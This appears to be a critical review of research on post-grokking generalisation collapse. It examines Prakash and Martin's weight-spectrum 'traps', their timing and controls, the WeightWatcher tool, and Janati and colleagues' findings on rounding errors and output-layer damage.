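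When Prakash and Martin averaged the logits over all pairs of numbers, the pattern for addition was far stronger after the collapse than at the peak. This is weak evidence that the algorithm survived and something else masked it, because averaging over pairs with the same answer can make even a lookup table appear to add perfectly, provided every answer occurs in the training set. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) show this in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*.

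### Do traps cause the collapse, or warn of it?

In the run with weight decay, which is the most useful control, the network kept nearly all its test accuracy but still developed two traps in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer had one trap whether the collapse was severe or slight. A network can therefore generalise well with a few traps, so any warning based on traps would have to depend on their number or size.

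In the third paper, Prakash and Martin test individual traps instead of the exponent, replacing each trap with a random vector. On MNIST, replacing a first-layer trap weakened the network's bias towards answering 5. For most traps, however, the replacement either lowered test accuracy further, along with training accuracy, or made little difference. The traps seem to have become part of how the network computes its answers, since removing them should restore accuracy if they were simply damage on top of a good solution.

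They obscure this result by calling a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, even when the network needs the trap. They can estimate a trap's influence without test data by feeding the network random inputs and measuring how much its outputs change when the trap is replaced. This shows how much the trap matters within one network, but not whether it helps or hurts.

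Prakash and Martin also tried to control for scale with an MNIST run that used smaller starting weights. Traps again appeared only in the collapse, and they conclude that traps don't merely track the norm. But the average norm in that run went from 17.5 to 16.8 and then to 27.6 in the collapse, so the norm was also distinctly higher there. They give the initialisation scale as 4, which should produce a starting norm of about 47, so the description of the run may also be wrong. In any case, uniform scaling can't create traps, because σ grows with the weights. It would be more relevant to compare traps with the size of the few largest weights, which is much simpler to compute.

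Prakash and Martin claim that the exponent gives early warning, but their accounts of the timing differ. In 2025 they wrote that its drop below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the fall in test accuracy. In the 2026 extension, they place the drop just after the fall. They describe the traps as appearing right at the onset.

Limited evidence suggests that a trap may appear before the collapse. One chart, labelled as showing the second layer right before the collapse, contains a single large trap. The 2025 paper also listed one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, but its text and another of its tables gave none, and the extension changed these entries to zero. Counting traps at closely spaced checkpoints around the one-million-step mark, in several runs, would show whether they precede the collapse. For now, traps are only a way to recognise a collapse without test data, which would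 still be useful if it proved reliable.

The number of runs is also uncertain. The list of settings gives a single random seed, while a table caption refers to various seeds. In the third paper, Prakash and Martin report that the order of events was the same across seeds, but they support this with descriptions instead of numbers. The number of traps seems to vary widely, with a spread of 5.6 around an average of 7.5.

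The third paper adds an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained to combine pairs of facts. Traps again accompanied a late fall in test accuracy. Prakash and Martin place the first checkpoint of the collapse at 1.5 million steps, where the run ended, so the run shows little of what happens afterwards. They also found many traps in two of OpenAI's released language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They rightly treat this as a reason to investigate, since they have no evidence that those models generalise poorly.

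### Independent evidence

According to TWIML AI's *Grokking, Generalization Collapse, and the Dynamics of Training Deep Neural Networks*, Martin founded Calculation Consulting and wrote WeightWatcher, the open-source program that computes both measures. Anyone can inspect the program, but the results depend on choices built into it, such as the cut-off for the tail and the margin beyond which an eigenvalue counts as a trap. A convincing replication would come from another group and vary those choices, but none appears to exist yet.

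The closest independent work is by Janati and colleagues, who trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with Muon, an optimiser whose steps stay nearly the same size even when gradients are tiny. The networks grokked and later lost their test accuracy. But training accuracy fell too, in one case to 21%, and the networks they followed for longer soon recovered, so this is not anti-grokking as Prakash and Martin define it.

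They traced the failures largely to rounding errors in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When training restarted from the same saved states, all five networks failed with the ordinary calculation, and none failed within 100,000 steps with a more accurate one. Prakash and Martin used squared error and about sixteen significant digits on MNIST, so these rounding errors can't explain the collapse in that experiment. They could matter for the modular addition run, but Prakash and Martin's settings table for that run lists only the architecture, not the loss or the precision.

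Janati and colleagues also trained a new output layer for each failed network, using only the training examples and keeping the rest of the network frozen. This restored test accuracy to between 98% and 100%, so the features had survived and the damage was in the output layer. In a variant with normalisation, the damage came from the embeddings instead, and a new output layer recovered anywhere from 3% to 94%. The same check on the collapsed MNIST network would take minutes and would show whether ten million steps had destroyed the network's features or only damaged its output layer.
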